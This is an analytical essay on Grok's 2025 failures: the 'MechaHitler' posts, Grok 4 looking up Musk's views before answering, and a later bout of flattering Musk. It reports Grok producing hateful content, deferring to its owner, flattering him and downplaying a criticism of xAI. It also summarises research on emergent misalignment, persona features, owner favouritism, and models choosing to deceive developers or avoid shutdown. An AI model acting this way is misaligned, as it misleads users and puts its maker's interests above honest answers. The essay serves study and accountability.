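xAI made three promises in its May statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that no employee could modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to whatever the automated systems missed. The Hitler posts of 8 July tested all three after less than eight weeks.

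xAI began publishing its prompts at once and lists a public collection for both the Grok assistant and the @grok bot. By July, the collection lacked one of the instructions that the company blamed for the Hitler posts. Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and urged it to publish new prompts automatically whenever they went live. With manual updates, a live prompt stays unpublished if nobody remembers to upload it.

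In its July explanation, xAI blamed the wording of its instructions and did not accuse anyone of evading review. The new checks may therefore have stopped unauthorised edits, as the company promised, but not a bad edit that went through review. A reviewer can read a sentence about not being afraid to offend people and find it harmless, so someone has to test the model with that sentence to learn its effect. xAI ran such tests after the incident, so it presumably could have run them beforehand.

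**Monitoring.** In a statement Willison reproduced, xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. It did not say whether the monitoring team or angry users had alerted it. Grok's first posts disowning the material appeared at around 6 PM Eastern time, according to PolitiFact, and its announcement that xAI was removing the posts followed an hour later. The faulty update stayed live for 16 hours. The May replies had also stopped within a day, before the team existed, so any improvement in response time was small.

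The published prompts let outsiders see what xAI tells Grok to do and when the wording changes, and test a suspicious line themselves. Dave Lee could connect the Holocaust reply to the "extremely skeptical" instruction only because xAI had published it. But even a complete and current collection of prompts would leave much out. An employee who changes the live prompt directly, as someone apparently did in May, doesn't have to update the public copy. Text that other software inserts, like the "Post Analysis" that Fraser suspected, may not appear there either.

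A prompt file doesn't show changes to training either. When The Decoder's April tests prompted a call for xAI to disclose its other means of control, Babuschkin replied "Good point". In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta asked companies to disclose such changes when made in response to a news story or an executive's decision, and to keep audit trails of what their models produce. She welcomed xAI's publication of its prompts but warned that it could turn out to be "transparency theater" and end as soon as it embarrassed Musk.

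## Failure to control behaviour, tested on the Hitler posts of July 2025

The February and May edits reveal little about whether xAI could control Grok, since apparently nobody tested either one before deploying it. The July 2025 incident is better evidence. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI was trying to make it less left-wing, as he wanted, when it began to praise Hitler.

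### From the upgrade to the apology

On 21 June, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Outsiders do not know whether xAI trained on any of the replies.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Over the holiday weekend, xAI also revised Grok's published system prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Wyatt Walls, who had found the February instruction, noticed that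 xAI had also removed lines about being cautious with X posts and web search results.

Grok's answers soon changed, and Mowshowitz collected several that users had received before the Hitler posts. In one, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be harmful, citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood, Grok replied that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics blamed them for progressive content.

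At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the software around Grok. It was already morning in Poland, and Polish users were the first to notice a difference, according to *MechaHitler*, a documentary video by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. A day earlier, Grok had answered their political questions with neutral summaries, but now it was swearing at their politicians.

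The posts that made the news began around 8 AM Pacific. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had celebrated the deaths of children in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas. When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named Steinberg and added a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. In later replies it recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", described the Nazi camps with approval, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. Other users got it to write rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to suggest how to break into his home. Stancil later reported seeing hundreds of Grok's posts about him.

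Grok's behaviour was inconsistent. It condemned Hitler in some replies. CBS News reported that Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the woman, then made further antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation.

By its own account, xAI noticed the posts that morning but didn't switch off the bot's text replies until 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. On 12 July the company apologised and published an explanation.

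### xAI's explanation

*groks instructies*, a Dutch-language web page, preserves xAI's full statement. xAI blamed an "upstream code path", which presumably means software that assembles the bot's input before it reaches the model. The update of 7 July caused this software to append instructions that xAI had stopped using, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other service running on Grok.

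The restored instructions told Grok, among other things, to:

- mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post;
- be "maximally based", internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology;
- tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct";
- be extremely sceptical, and not defer blindly to mainstream authority or media;
- understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in the reply;
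- reply like a human, keep it engaging, and not repeat information from the original post.

After testing, xAI blamed three of these lines: those about offending people, reflecting the post's tone, and replying like a human. It said they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

This mechanism is plausible. If someone tags the bot under a post that sneers at Jews, most chatbots would be trained to answer coolly or refuse, but this bot's standing instructions are to reply in the same tone. It is also instructed not to repeat what the post already said, so a reply that agrees with the post has to go a little further. When the user answers and tags the bot again, the model's input includes its own hateful reply. Language models tend to keep a character consistent, so that reply makes another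 like it more likely. The line about offending people removes one of the few things that might have stopped the bot.

An 80,000 Hours video suggests that the same loop may have run through X as a whole. Users mostly shared the worst screenshots, so if Grok searched X for current posts while writing its answers, it would have found many that portrayed it as a Nazi. Nobody outside xAI knows exactly how Grok used search.

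xAI also described its usual tests. It said that it evaluates each new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the whole system, including the bot's special prompt, against the range of personalities found on X. These would have been the right tests, but the company did not claim to have run them on the update of 7 July. Afterwards it simulated the threads that had gone wrong to confirm the fix.

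### Johnston's objection

Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. This roughly agrees with the company's later explanation, since both describe the bot as echoing extremists. Musk's explanation also fits many of the posts, especially those about Stancil, where Grok first refused but complied when users asked it to speak hypothetically.

The historian Angus Johnston reviewed Grok's posts and rejected the explanation. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, quoted him as saying that Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, with no earlier bigotry for it to copy. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

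In the exchange that led to the Steinberg reply, the user had asked who a woman was. The troll's own posts were vile, but they attacked white children and did not mention Jews. An instruction to match the tone of a thread could make Grok nasty, but the antisemitic catchphrase wasn't in the thread, so it had to come from the model's training or from posts that Grok had retrieved. The instruction to mention any related "backstory" may have encouraged Grok to volunteer the phrase, and the instruction not to fear giving offence may have made Grok less likely to hold it back. xAI's explanation therefore accounts better for how the posts escalated than for how they began.

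### Were the instructions enough?

The timing supports xAI's account. Grok's behaviour became much worse overnight and improved once the company deleted the instructions. Both changes happened faster than a model can be retrained. Engadget noted that after the bot returned, users called for "MechaHitler" to come back and Grok dismissed the episode as a bug. The private Grok app also seems to have behaved normally throughout, which suggests the cause was specific to the bot on X.

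But part of the problem existed before the update. The Hollywood reply and the first-person reply about Epstein both came before the Hitler posts, and the Epstein reply, on 6 July, definitely came before the deprecated instructions returned. Some of the restored text had also been in use before, including the line about extreme scepticism, which was in the prompt that xAI published in May. Grok wrote one reply that month doubting the Holocaust's death toll, but it did not recommend Hitler.

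The published prompt line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI deleted after the posts, was an early suspect but is unlikely to have been the main cause. It had been live before the update without producing anything as bad, and xAI did not include it in its own list of causes. The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which was released a day later and had other problems but did not produce another day of posts praising Hitler. Solomon Messing, the researcher who suspected a change in training, told Engadget that relying on one such line to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape.

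The obvious experiment is to give xAI's instructions to other companies' models and put them in the same threads. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like the Hitler posts, and Bicking, whose argument Willison relayed, thought much the same. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the restored instructions, although it would cost little to run.

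The nearest substitute is *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which showed models a handful of reckless answers about money or extreme sports, then asked them unrelated questions and counted how often the replies were clearly misaligned. The researchers varied only how they presented the harmful text. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the financial answers as reference documents, none of its replies to the unrelated questions were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the style of the text, 68% were. Harmless text with the same instruction had no such effect. So the misalignment came from combining harmful text with an instruction to continue its style, and an instruction to reflect the tone of a hostile thread creates much the same combination.

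In a simpler version of the test, which only presented the bad answers as examples of how to respond, Gemini was the most susceptible, xAI's Grok 4.1 was moderately so, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect. Grok 4.1's rate of misaligned replies rose to 35% for finance and 19% for sports when the bad answers appeared as its own earlier turns in the conversation and the researchers told it to continue in that style. The rate stayed below 2% when the same text appeared as the output of a software tool.

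This supports both xAI's mechanism and Bicking's reply to it. An instruction to match a bad example can make some models behave badly in general but has little effect on others, so the training matters as much as the instruction. It doesn't show that Grok was uniquely fragile, because Gemini did worse. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the model that ran on X in July 2025 or use hateful posts by strangers. I think their results make xAI's account plausible but don't confirm it.

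### Trust in posts as sources

Grok may also have treated posts on X as evidence. If it searched for information about the Steinberg account, it could easily have found people making the surname joke. Several users told CBS News's reporters or one another that the bot appeared to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Such a search would answer Johnston's objection, because the antisemitism could enter the model's input without appearing in the visible thread.

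The weekend changes make this more likely. xAI had removed Grok's instructions to be cautious about X posts and added one to distrust the media. A model that follows the revised instructions gives less weight to newspapers and more to anonymous accounts.

Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that such cautions can work. They hid an instruction to copy the harmful style inside a user's message, which made between 40% and 56% of replies misaligned. When they added a system message telling the model to treat that block of text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero out of 105 replies in every condition. Their prompts were fixed, and an actual attacker would try harder. Still, removing such a caution from a bot that constantly reads strangers' posts looks like a bad idea.

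Retrieval alone can't explain everything Grok posted that day, though. Grok had read X since its launch, and people had posted antisemitic jokes there throughout, so something must have changed how Grok used them.

### Training towards a political target

Before xAI's explanation came out, Goedecke bet in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard* that xAI had used reinforcement learning with people scoring the answers, because the posts seemed to him too extreme for a system prompt to produce. He also correctly expected that the prompt would contain something odd.

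80,000 Hours reports decent evidence that xAI had quietly switched the bot to a new reasoning model over the holiday weekend. If so, the bot was already running on a different model when the old instructions came back. That would explain why its answers had shifted by 6 July, and why instructions that xAI had once considered acceptable now had such ugly results. xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model would then be true of the update, but misleading because it left out the new model's part in that day's posts.

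Musk said something similar. On 12 July, the day of the apology, he posted that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The AI news site Maginative reproduced the post, in which "foundation model" refers to the product of pretraining. The company was telling the public that the model was not at fault while its owner was complaining about it. Both can be right if the update triggered the posts and the model was prone to producing them, but Musk's version is much less reassuring.

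The evidence best fits two stages. In the first, around 4 July, a new prompt, a new model or both made Grok more partisan and less careful about its sources. In the second, on the night of 7 July, that version of Grok received the old instructions to match the tone of whatever it read. The account of the second stage is based on xAI's statement and the timing. The account of the first is based on a few dated answers, the published prompt and some informed guesses, so its details could easily be wrong.

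### Emergent misalignment

Several commentators suggested a more specific way that training could have gone wrong. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly in general. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn the user. The training examples did not mention politics or violence, yet the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about other things.

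The researchers also trained models on secure code and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither had the same effect. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough by themselves. The effect seemed to depend on the kind of assistant the training examples showed, one that would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

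In June 2025, a few weeks before the Hitler posts, OpenAI published a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a tool that separates this activity into about 2.1 million features. Ten of these features had the most control over the bad behaviour.

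The strongest feature was active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activity of an ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made that model behave well. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including villains. Training it on bad answers makes it more likely to act like a villain, because a villain would give those answers, and it then shows the villain's other habits too.

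Later work has mostly supported this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature could make up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival account, in which training may also damage a model's general ability to keep its characters distinct and coherent.

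In the work closest to Grok's case, researchers trained models on harmless biographical facts that each fit Hitler without identifying him, and the models put the facts together and took on his persona. So a model can adopt a Hitler persona without being trained on Nazi opinions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard on three cases, one of them a Hitler persona. The safeguard is a prompt, added to the training examples, that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. It prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but using the same prompt, or even an innocent one of similar form, could still trigger the misalignment.

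This might apply to xAI. If the company trained Grok on the "divisive facts" that users sent Musk in June, it was teaching the model to assert things that the rest of its training contradicts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. Even without any training, an instruction to be edgy and "based" might also activate the sarcastic and toxic characters that OpenAI found.

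But no public evidence shows that training of this kind caused the posts of 8 July. xAI has not released the training data or the model's internal measurements, and nobody outside the company has reported finding a toxic persona in that week's version of Grok. The behaviour also fits only partly. Emergent misalignment normally appears across many subjects, whereas Grok's worst posts came mostly in political or deliberately provocative threads. Mowshowitz noticed that elsewhere it still criticised Trump for weakening the National Weather Service.

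The Grok app's normal behaviour doesn't rule the theory out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model that had learned bad habits from posts on X could similarly behave well in private chats and pre-release tests but misbehave in threads on X. This remains speculation about Grok, but the possibility makes the app's normal behaviour weaker evidence for xAI's account than it first appears.

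It is also unclear how hard the problem would be to fix. Wang and colleagues restored their misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave a similar model up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and found that it passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled its original training. If xAI had this problem, a quick fix might have hidden it without removing it.

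### The "skill issue" argument

Mowshowitz called Grok's failure a "skill issue", gaming slang for a failure that is the player's fault, not the game's. He thought a skilled developer could give a chatbot right-leaning politics without also making it praise Hitler. The developer would have to move the model towards the intended character and away from similar but unpleasant ones.

roon, whose recipe was thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions, explained why shortcuts fail. Most of the authoritative-sounding text on the internet, such as Wikipedia and news articles, leans left-liberal, and the assistant character that developers train feels natural in that company. Getting it even to the centre is hard. A prompt can order it to be right-wing, but its style, taboos and general outlook stay where they were, and the result is a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".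 Good training examples can carry a model across the gap.

Goedecke describes the same problem in spatial terms. A base model contains a large space of possible personalities, and post-training selects a region of it. The developer can push the model in a direction but does not control which traits it picks up along the way. Training a model to write insecure code also pushes it towards Nazism, apparently because the two are close together in human-written text. Pushing a model to the right can likewise carry it past ordinary conservatism. He calls Grok's behaviour a failure of degree, and compares it with the GPT-4o update that flattered users too much and with Google's image generator of February 2024, which favoured diversity so strongly that it drew black Nazis.

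Andreas Schou, an AI researcher, gave The American Prospect a more pessimistic explanation. He argues that chatbots seem "woke" because developers train them to be kind, truthful and free of bigotry, and that training them to be the opposite also brings in cruelty and Nazism. The article concludes that fine-tuning can't separate these associations without degrading the model. If that were true, xAI's failure would reflect a limit of the technology and would be little evidence about xAI's engineers.

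I don't find this convincing. Grok's answer about Democrats, from the days before the Hitler posts, was a fairly conventional conservative complaint about taxes and government dependency, so Grok could evidently express conservative views without Nazism at least some of the time. Goedecke also doubts that closeness in language has moral significance. He points out that in the 1980s "dungeons and dragons" would have been close to "satanic ritual sacrifice". Nobody has shown that the careful method fails, because there is no sign that xAI had tried it.

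xAI had a habit of trying the cheapest method. In February, Grok 3 told users that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty. According to 80,000 Hours, the company responded by telling it in the system prompt to stop, and users could still get it to say so with a little prodding. In July, Musk again spent his hours on the prompt. He wrote afterwards that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and the opposite extreme, for which he used a cruder name. The next day he complained that the internet has a mountain of left-wing nonsense, a smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense and little in between. His remedy was a new foundation model. roon would presumably have started with the post-training examples, which are cheaper and quicker to change.

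Goedecke worried that each failure would make the next more likely, because later models would be trained on press reports about "MechaHitler". Within days, and without any new training, Grok 4 was finding the meme through web search when users asked for its surname, as xAI admitted in a statement that Willison reproduced.

### How far July supports each explanation

There is strong evidence that xAI's process was weak, whether or not its account is true. If the account is accurate, an update put discarded instructions into a live product less than two days before a major launch, and nobody caught it until the next morning. If the cause was a new model or a political training run, xAI released it without testing it on enough hostile threads, since Polish users found the fault in a morning of ordinary arguments.

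There is moderate support for the explanation that xAI was unable to control Grok's behaviour. It could evidently stop Grok from praising Hitler, since the praise largely ended after xAI removed the instructions. But by 12 July it had not managed to make Grok reliably less left-wing without unwanted side effects. Musk tried to do this and said publicly that he had failed, which is about the clearest admission of an alignment failure that the head of an AI company has made. However, a few hours of prompt editing is a weak attempt, so the failure is better evidence that xAI lacked the skill or patience than that the task was beyond a lab with its resources.

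xAI's choices explain the direction in which Grok's behaviour moved, but very little of why it went as far as the Hitler posts. Someone at xAI had written instructions for Grok to be "based" and unafraid of giving offence, and someone had later withdrawn them. Yudkowsky's point that Musk gained nothing from MechaHitler still holds. There is good evidence that xAI wanted a more combative, more right-wing Grok, and that preference made an accident of this kind more likely, because the behaviour of a bot instructed to be polite and dull would have had to change more to produce such posts.

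## Unrequested deference, tested on Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI blamed the incidents of February, May and early July on instructions that somebody at the company had written. It had no such explanation for the next one. It released Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, and by the following day users were posting screenshots in which the new model, asked for its opinion on a political dispute, first looked up what Elon Musk thought.

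### What the testers found

The data scientist Jeremy Howard was the first to document the behaviour. He asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports that he paid $22.50 for a month's access and reproduced this on the first attempt. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the app displays them. In these steps, Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions and that the topic was controversial. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", a query that returns only Musk's own posts. It wrote that it was looking at his views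 "to see if they guide the answer", then answered "Israel".

The news site TechCrunch tested Grok on other subjects, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its stance on abortion and US immigration, and its immigration answer included a section on its alignment with those views. When asked about Israel and Palestine, it wrote that it would stay neutral but still searched for Musk's opinion.

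In *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, an AFP story published by eNCA, reporters asked Grok whether we should colonise Mars, and it gave Musk's opinion as its main response. The story also describes a user asking Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok studied the polls, checked Musk's recent posts and found no mention of the election. It then tried to work out what Musk would think, warning that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

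Most questions did not lead Grok to search for Musk's views. Grok left Musk out of most of its answers to AFP and did not consult his posts when TechCrunch asked about innocuous topics. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the example of a question about the best type of mango.

The results also varied between runs. When one user asked the same question about Israel and Palestine, again requesting a one-word answer, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's. It found no posts of its own on X, searched the web for reports of its stance, and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for each side. All this evidence comes from a small number of runs. Several people easily reproduced the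 searches for Musk's views, so they can't have been very rare, but nobody seems to have measured how often they happened.

### How Grok could arrive at its owner's opinion

Willison first considered the simplest explanation, an instruction in the system prompt. Grok readily repeated its prompt to him. For controversial questions, the prompt told it to look for sources representing all parties, and it did not mention Musk. Neither did the instructions for the search tool, which Grok also copied out. Willison therefore guessed that the model had inferred what to do. Combined with the reasoning steps that Grok displayed, his guess goes roughly like this:

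1. The prompt begins by telling the model that it is Grok 4, built by xAI.
2. The model knows from its training that Musk owns xAI.
3. A user asks for its opinion. The model has learned to regard itself as having none, but the user still wants an answer.
4. It looks for something that can stand in for an opinion of its own, and Musk's posts are one search away.
5. It reads them and answers accordingly.

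This explains why the wording mattered. A user who asks "Who should one support" isn't asking for Grok's own opinion, so Grok doesn't need a substitute for one. The run that ended in "Palestine" also fits, because Grok used reports about itself in place of Musk's posts. Willison thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended this behavior. The company later gave almost the same explanation, adding that the model searched for Musk's or xAI's statements "to align itself with the company".

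An experiment on other companies' models supports the first two steps. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two names next to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when one line in the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but on only 10% when the line identified it as a competing model. The effect extended to chief executives, though less uniformly. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai on 38% of the words when identified as ChatGPT and on 9% when identified as a rival, so it preferred Pichai in both conditions.

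So a model can start favouring a company just because its prompt names that company as its maker. Grok's prompt contained such a line. But this doesn't explain why ChatGPT, which can also name its maker, isn't known for looking up Altman's posts. One possible reason is that Grok can search X by author, and Musk often posts there about politics.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a slightly different mechanism in an Associated Press report, published by The Journal as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. She thought Grok took "Who do you support?" to mean "Who does xAI leadership support?" In that case Grok misread the question but was not deferring to anyone. Her account also fits the effect of the wording. It fits the mayoral answer less well, since a model that was only reporting Musk's position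 could have stopped when it found that he hadn't stated one.

### Hidden instructions or training

A hidden instruction remains possible. xAI's public collection of prompts was incomplete that month, and Grok could have left something out when it repeated its own prompt. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, asked for its prompt and got only a message that Grok could not show it. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, then added that it might be a display bug caused by formatting tags in the prompt that the interface could not render.

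More recent evidence keeps the possibility open for Grok in general. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (October 2026) described a study of voting advice by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. The researchers found additional, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests, and found that its recommendations depended heavily on what it retrieved. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. This fits Willison's idea of a model that has no opinion until it searches for one.

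The variation between runs is evidence against a hidden order to consult Musk. After the May edit about South Africa, Grok made nearly identical points in replies to unrelated posts, whereas Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views, sometimes for its own, and usually for neither. An order with carefully worded conditions could produce some of that pattern, but it would not easily explain why the same question led to different searches.

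Training is harder to rule out. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, told the Associated Press that changes to the system prompt had explained Grok's earlier strange behaviour, but that this behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok". One possibility is that xAI trained Grok to hold Musk's opinions. That is unlikely to fully explain the searches, because a model that had learned his opinions would have less need to look them up.

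In the other version of the explanation, xAI scored answers during reinforcement learning partly by how well they agreed with Musk. Grok 4 could then have learned that checking his posts raised its score. Earlier Grok models were certainly less deferential. Fortune noted in February 2025 that the chatbot had already gone against its maker several times.

But there is no direct evidence that xAI used such a rule, and the effect of the wording counts against it. The rule would have given Grok the same reason to check Musk's posts when asked whom "one" should support. The increase in deference also has a more innocent explanation, which is that Grok 4, unlike Grok 3, chose its own searches. A system card with details of the training could have helped settle the question, but xAI released Grok 4 without one.

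### The surname and the feedback loop

Grok 4 had a second fault with a similar cause. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave some of them that as the answer. As with the political questions, users had asked the model about itself, and it took an answer from the web because it had none of its own.

This creates a feedback loop, which retrieval makes fast. A chatbot produces an outrageous answer and people write about it. The chatbot then finds their reports and repeats the outrageous content as a fact about itself, and people write about that too.

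xAI tried to break this fast loop with words. It added an instruction, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and that Grok should avoid searching in such cases. The company later appended "even when asked", presumably because users had been asking. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing chatbots for ideological bias, prints a deployed Grok 4 prompt with a further line, which requires Grok to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" that turn up in search results.

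Goedecke had worried about a slower loop that runs through the training of later models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by training several small language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown.

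The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. The benefit of the good examples persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

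The harm from bad examples was less robust. It disappeared on questions that the researchers had not written matching documents for. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily target a fault that the model already shows clearly. So Goedecke's worry has some support, mainly from the improvement when discussion of AI was removed, but a few thousand articles about "MechaHitler" need not make the next Grok behave badly.

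Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI assistants in general affects models. Text about one named chatbot might have a stronger effect on a model whose prompt gives it that name, but they did not test this. Their results also suggest that xAI could reduce the problem by adding many examples of an AI behaving well to its training data, which is well within its means. In the study, adding them only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit.

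### Did the July fix repair the model?

xAI acknowledged the searches for Musk's views in two steps. By 13 July, a developer's comment in the prompt noted that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". As The Decoder reported, the comment added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July the company announced that it had changed the prompt. Grok's answers now had to "stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned perspective.

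The comment of 13 July is the best evidence that the new line masked the problem without fixing it. If an instruction had caused the searches, xAI could have deleted it. Instead, xAI added an instruction and said in the prompt that the model itself needed work.

An instruction that covers up an unwanted behaviour can still be useful. The line names the behaviour precisely, and a capable model should mostly obey it. General appeals to fairness seem to have much less effect. Lehr and colleagues had models rate job applicants and software products connected to different AI models. The answers favoured the option linked to the responding model's supposed identity 65.6% of the time, and 64.9% of the time when the researchers added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased".

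Outsiders could test xAI's line at little cost by asking Grok 4 the same hundred political questions through the API, with and without the line, and counting its searches for Musk's views. If the searches came back whenever the line was missing, the model still had the disposition. The test would also show whether the promised fix to the model worked.

The line bars Grok from taking its opinions from Musk, but it doesn't cover Grok's opinion of him, which is also part of the problem.

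### The flattery of November 2025

Four months later, the @grok bot began praising Musk to an absurd degree. For about a week, users found that it ranked him first in any comparison, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James*. MobileSyrup (2025) collected the bot's claims that he was a better fighter than Mike Tyson, smarter than Albert Einstein and a better film star than Tom Cruise. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* added that Grok rated him funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. One reply recorded by The Independent placed his intelligence "among the top 10 minds in history".

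Many of the posts soon disappeared. Henry Moore reported for the British radio station LBC that by 21 November the bot had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people.

Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. This is probably true of some of the posts. Once users had noticed the pattern, they had a reason to ask for sillier comparisons, and questions about resurrection were not sincere requests for information. But The Daily Beast objected that many of the prompts were open-ended. The journalist Jules Suzdaltsev had asked for the greatest person in history without naming candidates, and Grok chose Musk. Even when a user asks Grok to compare Musk with LeBron James, the model is free to pick James.

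It isn't clear whether the July fault also caused the flattery. A new model or an edit to the bot's own prompt could also have caused it. In both episodes, Grok treated its owner as special when nobody in the conversation had asked it to. If xAI did repair the underlying model after July, the repair did not prevent the flattery.

### Later tests of owner favouritism

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used a preregistered method to test whether Grok favours its owner more than other chatbots favour theirs, which screenshots cannot show. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

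The researchers used a partiality score to measure whether a company's models were kinder to it than to its rivals, and kinder to it than other models were when given the same stories. A model would score 1 if it were always as favourable as possible to its own company and as harsh as possible to the others, and 0 if it showed no favouritism.

xAI's models scored highest at 0.15, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.08, Anthropic's at 0.05 and OpenAI's at 0.04. The researchers found no evidence of favouritism in the models of Google, Meta and Alibaba. xAI's models were therefore about four times as partial as OpenAI's. The company's worse press doesn't explain this, because the method compares how different models treat the same story.

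One of the stories was a blog post about Grok 4 consulting Musk's posts. A prompt asked Grok 4.3 how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI in light of it. Grok replied that no changes were needed, called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk", and counted xAI's openness and quick response in the company's favour. The researchers picked this answer as an especially biased one, so it is not typical.

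Finke and Casper reached the models through an API, so the favouritism probably came from the models themselves, unless hidden instructions accompanied the requests. They consider three possible causes, which their data cannot distinguish: the company intended the favouritism, the company's training or prompts produced it by accident, or the model inferred on its own that protecting its maker was useful.

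At all four companies with a significant effect, the newest models were the least partial. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.18, and the newer Grok 4.3 scored 0.13. The newer models may actually be less partial, or they may have recognised the test more often.

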